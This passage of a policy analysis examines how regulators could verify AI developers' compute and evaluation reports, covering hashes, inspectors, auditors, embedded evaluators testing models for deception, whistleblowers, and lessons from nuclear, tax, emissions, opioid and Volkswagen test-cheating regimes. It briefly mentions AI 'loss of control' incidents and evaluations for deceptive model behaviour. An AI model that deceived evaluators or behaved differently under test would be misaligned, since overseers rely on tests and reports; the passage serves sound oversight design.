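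Neither method helps if the provider hands over the wrong model. Baker and colleagues treat verifying that outputs came from the declared model as a separate problem from verifying evaluation results. The institute can use a hash of the model's parameters to confirm that the file it tests is the one the provider declared. Confirming that customers or staff use the same model is harder. An inspector can pick random requests from the usage logs and rerun them on the tested copy with the same settings and the same random choices. A different model would soon produce different text, but the same model occasionally would too, because of rounding differences between chips. Baker and colleagues list the exact repetition of inference among the details that still need working out. The hash also covers only the parameters, so it would still match if the provider used the tested model with much better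 scaffolding.

Keeping test conditions the same across reporting periods would be the least burdensome measure. The regulator would set the harness, compute limit and scoring rule for a few core tests, and providers would also report their best result under any conditions they chose. When the regulator updated the conditions, providers would test one older model under both the old and new ones. This wouldn't stop a provider from inventing a score, but it would prevent comparisons between scores obtained under different conditions, such as the 99.9% and 7.8%.

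A regulator could introduce standard conditions, hashes and saved transcripts in the first reporting period, since they need no new technology. It could then run its own tests to check the entries that matter most or look most doubtful, such as a cyber score that has barely changed while internal use has tripled.

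## Auditors, inspectors and employees as checks

A government institute can repeat a provider's tests on its own machines, but only for models it knows about. Someone has to inspect the company from inside or hear from an employee to find model B, the abandoned training run that the specimen provider entered under research.

### What a visitor can find out

The reader of a report sees logs that the provider chose and exported. An inspector on site can ask an engineer to open the software that assigns jobs to chips and list August's largest jobs. If the list doesn't match the exported log, the provider needs to explain the difference.

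An inspector can also look for projects omitted from the report. Somebody had to request the 80,000 chips used to run model B, a manager had to approve the cost, and staff eventually met and decided to abandon the project. The developer may describe the work as "research" in its report, but whoever requested the chips probably described it as a training run.

Inspectors can also interview staff. An inspector can separately ask a researcher, a data-centre engineer and someone in finance which job used the most chips in August. If two of them describe one big model and the third describes hundreds of small experiments, the inspector can investigate the discrepancy. Interviews work less well when staff lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues include them among their six ways of verifying an agreement because they are simple and need no new technology.

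METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in this way. For a 2025 review, it asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that mattered most to METR's assessment. When it reviewed part of the February 2026 report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions and shared five passages removed from the public version. METR still had to rely on Anthropic's word for the answers, but questions about particular sentences make it harder for a company to stay vague.

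Access during development also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models couldn't have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it has an interest in getting more access, but the argument is sound for any model that stays in-house.

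### Auditing promises or checking figures

Most audits in current laws and bills check whether a company follows its safety rules. For example, if a provider has committed in its framework to testing every model for cyber-attack skills before staff start using it, the auditor picks some models and checks that they were tested in time. To verify the provider's figures, the auditor would instead have to check whether the company really had 1,104 million chip-hours and what it did with them.

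The specimen provider could pass the first kind of audit with model B missing from its report, because staff never used the model and a safety framework doesn't have to include any promise about counting chip-hours.

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit is of the first kind. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an auditor would state whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor might ask how the company compiles its filings but wouldn't have to recalculate anything. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a yearly audit of compliance and internal controls, according to Mondaq's summary.

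For the very large developers, the FRONTIER Act adds independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, that would judge whether a company's framework and practices are good enough, including for models it uses only internally. A verifier could reasonably argue that it needs the chip records to know which models exist. The bill doesn't include this point, but it requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for these assessments, which could include a reconciliation of chip-hours.

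### Who hires the auditor, and who hears the result

| Design | Who hires or chooses the outsider | What the government receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, annual audit | The company; the auditor must have no financial conflicts | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days after the company gets the report | Signed in July 2026; audits start in January 2028 |
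| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The company; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | A redacted report within 30 days, and probably an unredacted copy | House bill, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, verification organisation | The company, from those with a licence | A full report at least every six months; word of an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | House bill, not passed |
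| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic; METR takes no pay | No announced duty to report to government; METR publishes its findings | Started in October 2026 |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI; at least one, Transluce, takes no pay | No announced duty to report to government; the assessors publish findings | Agreements announced in November 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act would give both auditors and verifiers access to the staff, systems and unredacted records they reasonably need. But a company could forbid its annual auditor to take notes or copy anything. That might be tolerable for an auditor reading a safety policy, but nobody can reconcile the bills of several compute providers from memory. For verifiers, the bill allows only security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets, and the verifier must describe any serious limits on access in its report.

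The company would pay its annual auditor, but the fee couldn't depend on the result. The audit would go to the company first. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. They would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes to the finished report before the government saw it.

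The bill is unclear about how much of that annual audit the government could read. One clause gives the Under Secretary the redacted version, while another requires companies to hand over an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress would do well to settle this in favour of the second clause, because a regulator gains little from an audit if it sees only what the public sees.

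Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the bill in November. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's competing draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of the kinds the draft lists.

The 2025 text of AB 1405, a bill in the California legislature, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and collect reports of misconduct. Such a register helps a regulator exclude bad auditors, but it doesn't require companies to hire a good one.

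The White House accord of September 2026 is even weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies committed to having independent external auditors, but the commitment is voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and investigate and what the public learns.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

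Anthropic pledged in September to let outside evaluators, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge.

Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

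Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, and gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. It offers evaluators access as a substitute for publication. METR, an independent evaluator, may therefore be better placed than any regulator to check a compute report, though its visit is meant to assess risk.

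The other evaluators at Anthropic have more limited rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to work as an evaluator. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, but Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide points out. METR doesn't accept payment for its work but acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies provide it with access and tokens. An evaluator that depends on a company for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

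OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They assess the behaviour of models and the systems that monitor them, and none of them checks total compute use. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can choose what to look for within that run, but this won't help it find a run OpenAI hasn't mentioned.

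Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They may talk only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

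Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI had to approve each team member and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

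Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right based on the published terms. OpenAI intends a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which may bring the arrangement closer to the promise.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

In nearly all these designs, the company chooses who checks it. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

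Gujarat already required outside audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants for two years and left the old system in place for about half of them, chosen at random. For the rest, they made these changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
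- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The researchers also took measurements at plants under the old system to check the audits. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

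Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. The difference also appeared in the reports of auditors who worked under both systems at once, so better auditors can't explain it. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the fall came from the plants that polluted most.

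The experiment can't show which change produced the effect, because the researchers introduced them together. Anyone designing an AI law would want to know, since random assignment costs almost nothing while back-checks need skilled people. The regulator could also close a plant, so owners had reason to worry about a truthful report.

None of the AI designs assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund. The FRONTIER Act forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the client. METR and Transluce charge no fee and cover the cost themselves, which works for a few nonprofits with donors but probably wouldn't support a whole industry of auditors.

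The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a back-check. The Under Secretary could order another assessment of a very large developer at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. But the bill doesn't require these checks to be regular or random, or to be done by a different verifier. The nearest thing to pay for accuracy is a penalty that applies only to mistakes that are discovered. A verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

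Congress could adopt more of the package without much redrafting. The Under Secretary will already have a list of licensed verifiers, so a lottery could match them to companies, and a levy on the companies could fund the verifiers' pay. The lottery would have to exclude obvious conflicts, and with only a handful of companies and verifiers, that might leave little choice in some years. It would still stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier. Illinois and the voluntary programmes could start with back-checks alone, in which a second team repeats a few parts of each audit.

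### Employees who know about a missing run

Dozens of people at the specimen provider would know about model B, including the researchers who designed it, the engineers who kept 80,000 chips running and the managers who paid for it. If 50 people know and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the company limits the secret to five people, the chance falls to about 10%. The true chance is probably lower in both cases, because real colleagues don't decide independently. They share an employer, and often the same worries about their shares and careers.

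A more basic difficulty is that an employee who knows about model B must also know that it is missing from the report, which is confidential and which hardly anyone at the company will have read. A regulator could fix this with little extra work by requiring the head of each group that uses large numbers of chips to sign the list of training runs before the company files it. This would catch accidental omissions and mean that a company trying to hide a run would need more people to sign a false list.

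Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes accountants and the engineers who keep chips running. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. But no American law currently requires a company to list its training runs, so leaving one out may not be a breach.

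Illinois will protect "covered employees" who report violations of its law or a substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic AI risk, according to Mondaq. Large developers there must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. In the EU, the AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous tips in November 2025, and the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Anthropic's draft bill includes some whistleblower protections, but the section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office lists none.

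Neither California's AI law nor the EU directive offers whistleblowers a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and an employee of an AI company might qualify if the company had also deceived its investors. The same percentages of California's maximum fine for one violation would be $100,000 to $300,000. A senior researcher could easily have more than that at stake in company shares. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

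Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but uncertain in effect, because their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. There is little direct evidence from AI, since hardly anyone has had to file a compute report, and nobody appears to have exposed a false one by whistleblowing. A regulator should follow up tips but should not be reassured if none arrive.

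### Secrets, staff and the penalty for lying

The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports and supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. The bill has no matching exemption for the quarterly summaries on internal use, though general law already protects trade secrets and confidential business information. It limits federal access to the summaries to staff who need to know their contents, but every state attorney general could also opt in to receive them. That could put copies in 50 more offices, some of them surely less secure than the Commerce Department.

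If the detailed logs stay at the company and inspectors read them there, someone who broke into the regulator's files would learn how many chip-hours the company used, but not how its models work. Leaking the chip-hours would still be harmful.

Inspectors need to understand what they are looking at. METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks. A regulator that put the same effort into each of 15 companies every quarter would need about 37 full-time experts, assuming each works 45 weeks a year, or about nine if it reviewed each company once a year. The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but they also handled research funding, industrial policy and much else. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would pay a fee that covers only the cost of registering them, so Congress would have to fund the expert reviewers separately.

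Outside verifiers can take over some of the work, but they are scarce too. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether there are enough licensed verifiers and whether they are independent.

A state without technical inspectors can still sue an AI company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, claiming that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents and let lawyers question its employees under oath, but it is slow and usually starts after something has gone wrong.

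Penalties should also apply to people who vouch for a false report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused to give a verifier access could be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill also forbids verifiers to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything important. A verifier that did so could lose its licence, but the bill's fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victims would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence". Some immunity is reasonable, because few organisations would accept the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, but a fine for knowingly signing a false report wouldn't threaten honest verifiers.

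## What comparable reporting regimes have achieved

Regulators in other fields have checked periodic reports for decades, and some have measured how often the reports are wrong. The most useful evidence comes from nuclear safeguards, income tax, emissions trading, controls on opioid painkillers, and car exhaust tests.

### Nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. They report each month's arrivals and departures at a plant. About once a year, the operator measures everything on site, and the state then has 30 days to send a material balance report. The report includes the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

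*MUF = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory*

IAEA inspectors compare the report with the operator's records, count and weigh items, and send samples to laboratories. They also match shipments, so if one country reports sending 40 kilograms of plutonium abroad, another should report receiving it. Cameras and seals help them tell whether anyone moved material between visits.

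Material unaccounted for (MUF) is a residual, so inspectors compare it with its measurement error. They also need to know how much missing material would be dangerous. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses during manufacture. Some physicists think the figure is too high because a skilled designer would need less.

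Inspectors can easily check the balance at a power reactor because fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers. They can count the assemblies, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. The balance is much harder to check at a reprocessing plant, which chops up used fuel and dissolves it in acid to extract the plutonium. The operator has to estimate quantities from volumes and samples, and some plutonium sticks to the pipes or leaves with the waste. The IAEA expects the MUF at such a plant to have a standard error of about 1% of the plutonium that passes through.

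Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 times the error, which is 264 kilograms or 33 significant quantities.

Calculating the balance every month reduces the error in each balance to about 7 kilograms, but the operator then has to estimate the plutonium in the pipes while the plant is running. Errors that repeat every month, such as those from a badly calibrated tank, also add up over the year. At plants this large, the IAEA therefore relies heavily on cameras, its own measuring equipment and inspectors who are always on site.

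Japan had this problem at its smaller plant in Tokai. In 2003, the government disclosed that over 25 years the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have, a shortfall of about 3%. Officials later attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 kilograms to discarded fuel casings and 29 kilograms to radioactive decay. That left 59 kilograms, more than seven significant quantities. There is no evidence that Japan diverted any of it, but the accounts alone can't rule that out.

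Even when nuclear material accounts reveal a problem, someone has to investigate. At the THORP reprocessing plant in Sellafield, England, the accounts began to show a discrepancy in August 2004, but staff did not discover until April 2005 that a broken pipe had leaked 83 cubic metres of acid, containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium, into a sealed concrete cell.

All these checks start from material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors accounted for all of Iraq's declared highly enriched uranium, but they also discovered a large secret programme to enrich more. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly, in buildings that their routine inspections did not cover.

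In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that choose to sign it must also declare their uranium mines, their factories for enrichment equipment, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take swabs to look for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

Samples had already exposed a false declaration by North Korea. In 1992, it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors analysed the age of the plutonium in their samples and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

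The IAEA's yearly conclusions depend on how much it can check. For 2021, it concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a project of Hiroshima's regional government. It could reach that conclusion only for declared material in another 60 countries, where it was still looking into possible undeclared activities, and in 45 that had not brought the Additional Protocol into force. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, its conclusions cover only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

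Nobody can calculate a detection rate from this record, because a secret programme that inspectors missed might still be secret.

### Income tax

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can estimate an error rate for tax returns because it thoroughly audits a random sample of them. Its main independent records are forms filed by third parties. Employers report each worker's wages, banks report interest, and the taxpayer knows the IRS has these figures. The IRS receives almost no such reports of what customers pay a self-employed plumber.

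For each kind of income, the IRS calculates:

*share misreported = (income understated − income overstated) ÷ income that people should have reported*

For income that can be negative, such as business profits and losses, the IRS ignores the minus signs when it calculates the total.

The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) estimates that Americans didn't pay $696 billion of tax on time, or 15% of what they owed. The table shows how much of this comes from individuals understating their income.

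| What third parties report | Examples | Share misreported, 2014–2016 | Tax lost in 2022 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of it, and they also withhold tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Nearly all of it | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Some of it | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% | $71 billion |
| Little or none of it | Income from sole proprietorships, farms and rents | 55% | $179 billion |

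The percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the projections for 2022 assume people's behaviour hasn't changed since. No newer study is available. Johnson, who was the IRS's chief data officer when it published the 2024 study, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency has delayed the update due in autumn 2025.

Auditors don't find everything, so the IRS increases their results using a statistical estimate of what its best examiner would have found. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) shows that this adjustment raised the estimated yearly loss from individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. For sole proprietors (people who own an unincorporated business alone), the loss rose from $34 billion to $80 billion. Much of the 55% therefore depends on the adjustment, but even without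 it, sole proprietors would report far less accurately than wage earners.

The adjustment could also be too small, because it can't account for schemes that every examiner misses. In one trial, the IRS asked specialists in very wealthy taxpayers to review the same returns as its usual examiners, and the two groups generally found different problems. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), the agency doesn't publish standard errors because it combines so many methods.

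GAO also looked at the audit results for sole proprietors before the adjustment. About 65% had reported too little income, by $13,500 on average, while 7.5% had reported too much, by $3,500. Random mistakes would be more evenly divided, so some of the underreporting is probably deliberate. But poor record-keeping can also lead people to omit income, and the IRS can't reliably distinguish this from deliberate underreporting.

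It isn't clear from these figures that third-party reports make people report more accurately, because self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied this question with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

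The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat* gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, the overall rate was about 2%. Audits and threatening letters led people to report more of the income that nobody else reported, but had no measurable effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little to correct.

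NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* concludes that Danes pay their taxes mainly because cheating is difficult, and less because they are reluctant to cheat. The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, but not third-party reporting, so the comparison between evasion rates of 0.3% with third-party reporting and 37% without it isn't experimental. Still, the gap is so large that differences between taxpayers are unlikely to explain most of it.

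Companies can also respond to third-party reports by cheating on another line of the form. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied companies in Ecuador that had declared less revenue than other records implied. When the tax authority wrote to them about the difference, many declared more revenue. But they also declared 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue, so the state collected hardly any more tax. Costs were much harder for the authority to check.

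### Sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide

Under the US Acid Rain Program, a power station must hand over an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. The programme began in 1995 with the most polluting coal-fired plants and expanded to most others in 2000. At coal-fired plants, instruments in the chimney measure the sulphur dioxide concentration and the flow speed at least every 15 minutes. The operator sends the hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter.

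Operators calibrate the instruments daily. Once or twice a year, testers bring a second set of instruments to the chimney and compare the readings. If the plant's monitor reads consistently low, the operator has to scale up its later readings.

The rules for missing data give operators a financial reason to keep their monitors running. After a short failure, the operator fills the gap with the average of the hours before and after it. The operator must use higher figures for longer gaps and less reliable monitors. If a monitor has worked less than 80% of the time, the operator must assume the highest emissions the plant could produce. A plant that normally emits one ton an hour but could emit four would then need four allowances for each missing hour instead of one.

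The fine for a missing allowance was originally $2,000 a ton, several times the market price of an allowance. The operator must also make up the missing allowance the following year. Every plant had enough allowances in the first five years, and violations have been rare since. Power stations' emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, though cheap low-sulphur coal and later regulations contributed.

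Continuous measurement also prevents evasion timed to the gaps between measurements. Many American air monitors in towns have operated only one day in six, on a published schedule. Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that pollution was 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off.

The chimney monitors overstated emissions at some plants because the standard test used to check them did not account for gas swirling as it rises. Comparing the monitors with the test couldn't reveal this error because both shared it. The EPA introduced better test methods in 1999.

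The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, covers carbon dioxide from power stations, factories, airlines and, more recently, ships. Most power stations and factories calculate their emissions instead of measuring them in the chimney. For fuel, the formula is:

*CO₂ = fuel burned × energy per unit of fuel × CO₂ per unit of energy × share of the carbon that burns*

The regulator must approve each operator's monitoring plan, which specifies the meters, laboratory tests and calculations. The permitted error in measuring fuel ranges from 7.5% in the least demanding tier to 1.5% in the strictest, which generally applies to the largest sites. Operators report the previous year's emissions by 31 March.

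An accredited verifier must first compare the report with meter readings and fuel invoices, usually during a site visit. The verifier can approve the report only if it contains no material error, usually defined as one above 5% of total emissions, or 2% at sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes.

The operator has to correct any error the verifier finds, but the verifier plans the work to catch errors above the limit. At a site that reports two million tonnes, an error of almost 40,000 tonnes, worth about €2.8 million at €70 a tonne, could therefore go unnoticed.

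In most years of the EU Emissions Trading System, operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions have handed over enough allowances on time, according to the European Commission. An operator that falls short is fined €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne not covered, and still owes the missing allowances.

But this figure compares allowances with reported emissions, so it doesn't show that the reports were accurate. A company that secretly left out a tenth of its emissions would count as fully compliant. The American compliance figure has the same limitation, although its emissions data come from tested instruments. The EU publishes no error rate based on random audits like those of the IRS. EU operators also choose and pay their verifiers, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

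Verified reports corrected one large early mistake. Governments had based the first allocation of allowances largely on estimates from the companies that would receive them. When the first verified figures appeared in spring 2006, emissions were about 4% below the number of allowances, and the allowance price roughly halved within days.

### Opioid painkillers

US drug manufacturers and distributors report their transactions in the most tightly controlled drugs, including oxycodone and hydrocodone, to ARCOS, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) database. They report at least quarterly and list the drug, quantity, date and buyer. Because both report, the DEA can compare their records of a sale between them. Pharmacies don't report what they buy, so the DEA has only the distributor's record of those sales.

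The data were detailed enough for *The Washington Post*, which obtained the records for 2006 to 2012 after a court case, to trace 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills to individual pharmacies in 2019. According to the *Charleston Gazette-Mail*, distributors had sent almost nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That is more than 20,000 pills per resident. Many customers came from elsewhere, but anyone who had made this simple calculation would still have had reason to visit the pharmacy.

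The DEA had received these reports all along. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the agency had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis and hadn't used its data or its strongest enforcement powers effectively. Between 2002 and 2013, the DEA raised the yearly limit on oxycodone production by about 400%. It also issued fewer and fewer orders immediately suspending a company's or pharmacy's right to handle the drugs.

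ARCOS left out some opioids, and months could pass before the DEA saw a report of a delivery. Companies had to report suspicious orders as soon as they discovered them, but most sent these reports to local DEA offices. The inspector general found that the database at headquarters contained reports from only eight of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors.

Each distributor had only part of the information. If five of them each sent a pharmacy 200,000 pills, each knew only about its own shipment, and only the DEA could see that the pharmacy had received a million. In 2018, Congress required the agency to tell distributors how many suppliers a pharmacy had and how much it bought from them in total.

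Nobody knows how many lives earlier action would have saved. Some people who lost access to pills switched to heroin, and illegal fentanyl later caused most opioid deaths. But the DEA already had the data it needed to question the deliveries to Kermit.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before selling a new model, a car maker has to show that the model meets exhaust limits. In the laboratory, the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. Europe's test at the time took about 20 minutes. Using the same sequence for every car makes the results comparable, but it also lets engineers know exactly what the car will have to do.

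Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength, so repeating the test would have produced the same good result. On the road, it reduced the controls, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

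The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wasn't looking for fraud when it helped expose the difference. It expected American diesel cars to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013, it paid researchers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three cars and drive them on ordinary roads.

On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW tested with the same equipment mostly stayed near or below the limit, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation. The project cost less than $100,000.

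Even then, it took more than a year to establish the cause. The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December to update their software, but California's regulators tested them again and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

US regulators had already seen similar software in lorries. In 1998, seven diesel engine makers settled a case over it, and West Virginia University developed portable testing equipment as part of the settlement. But regulators continued to rely mainly on laboratory tests for cars.

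The EU made road tests compulsory for new car models from September 2017. To give manufacturers time to adapt, it initially allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. It later lowered this to 1.43 times, a margin that mainly allowed for the lower accuracy of portable instruments.

Car makers can also distort laboratory results without hidden software. The ICCT compared official carbon dioxide figures in Europe with drivers' actual fuel use and found that the average gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. Companies had learned to exploit loose test rules, for instance by choosing favourable tyres and temperatures.

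The EU has since introduced a stricter laboratory test, and new cars must record their own fuel use. In 2024, the European Commission published the first results from these records. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted 3.5 times as much as theirs. That gap did not require cheating, because it arose mainly from the test's assumption that drivers would charge their cars far more often than they did.

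### The property each regime tests

Iraq's case fits the distinction Baker and colleagues draw between declared and undeclared uses of AI chips. They also suggest presuming, as in nuclear inspections, that a state which refuses to cooperate has something to hide.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a security standard modeled on the IAEA's, in which equipment that monitors AI chips should reveal tampering, as a seal does, but doesn't have to make it impossible. Today's self-reported compute figures have no such protection, so they are most like a sole proprietor's tax return.

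The table matches each regime to an entry in the specimen AI report, or to a record behind it, and to one of the five properties of a good report.

| Regime | Closest match in AI reporting | Property it tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Chips held and chip-hours used (lines 1 and 2) | Completeness | Inspectors accounted for Iraq's declared uranium but missed its secret programme |
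| Income tax | Rented chips that the compute provider also reports | Correctness | Americans misreported 1% of wages, but 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting |
| US sulphur dioxide programme | Meter readings and job logs | Traceability | Each yearly total leads back to hourly readings, and violations have been rare |
| EU emissions trading | Training compute that the provider calculates with a formula (line 3) | Comparability | Operators follow common rules and tolerances, but nobody has measured the true error rate |
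| ARCOS | Compute providers' quarterly reports on their customers | Timeliness | The DEA received the data within months but took years to act |
| Car exhaust tests | Evaluation results (line 6) | Correctness outside the test | Volkswagen's cars passed in the laboratory and emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road |

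## Where the comparisons fail for AI

Nuclear inspectors, tax authorities and pollution regulators check very different things, but their methods share some assumptions. For example, most assume that the unit being counted means the same thing every year. An AI regulator can copy a method only if the method's assumptions also hold for AI, or if something else can replace them.

### What a FLOP is worth

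Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in the 1970s, when the IAEA adopted that figure. Some of the material decays, but at known rates, so inspectors can correct for it. Physicists disagree about the correct figure, but it will be the same in ten years, so inspectors can design a whole system around it.

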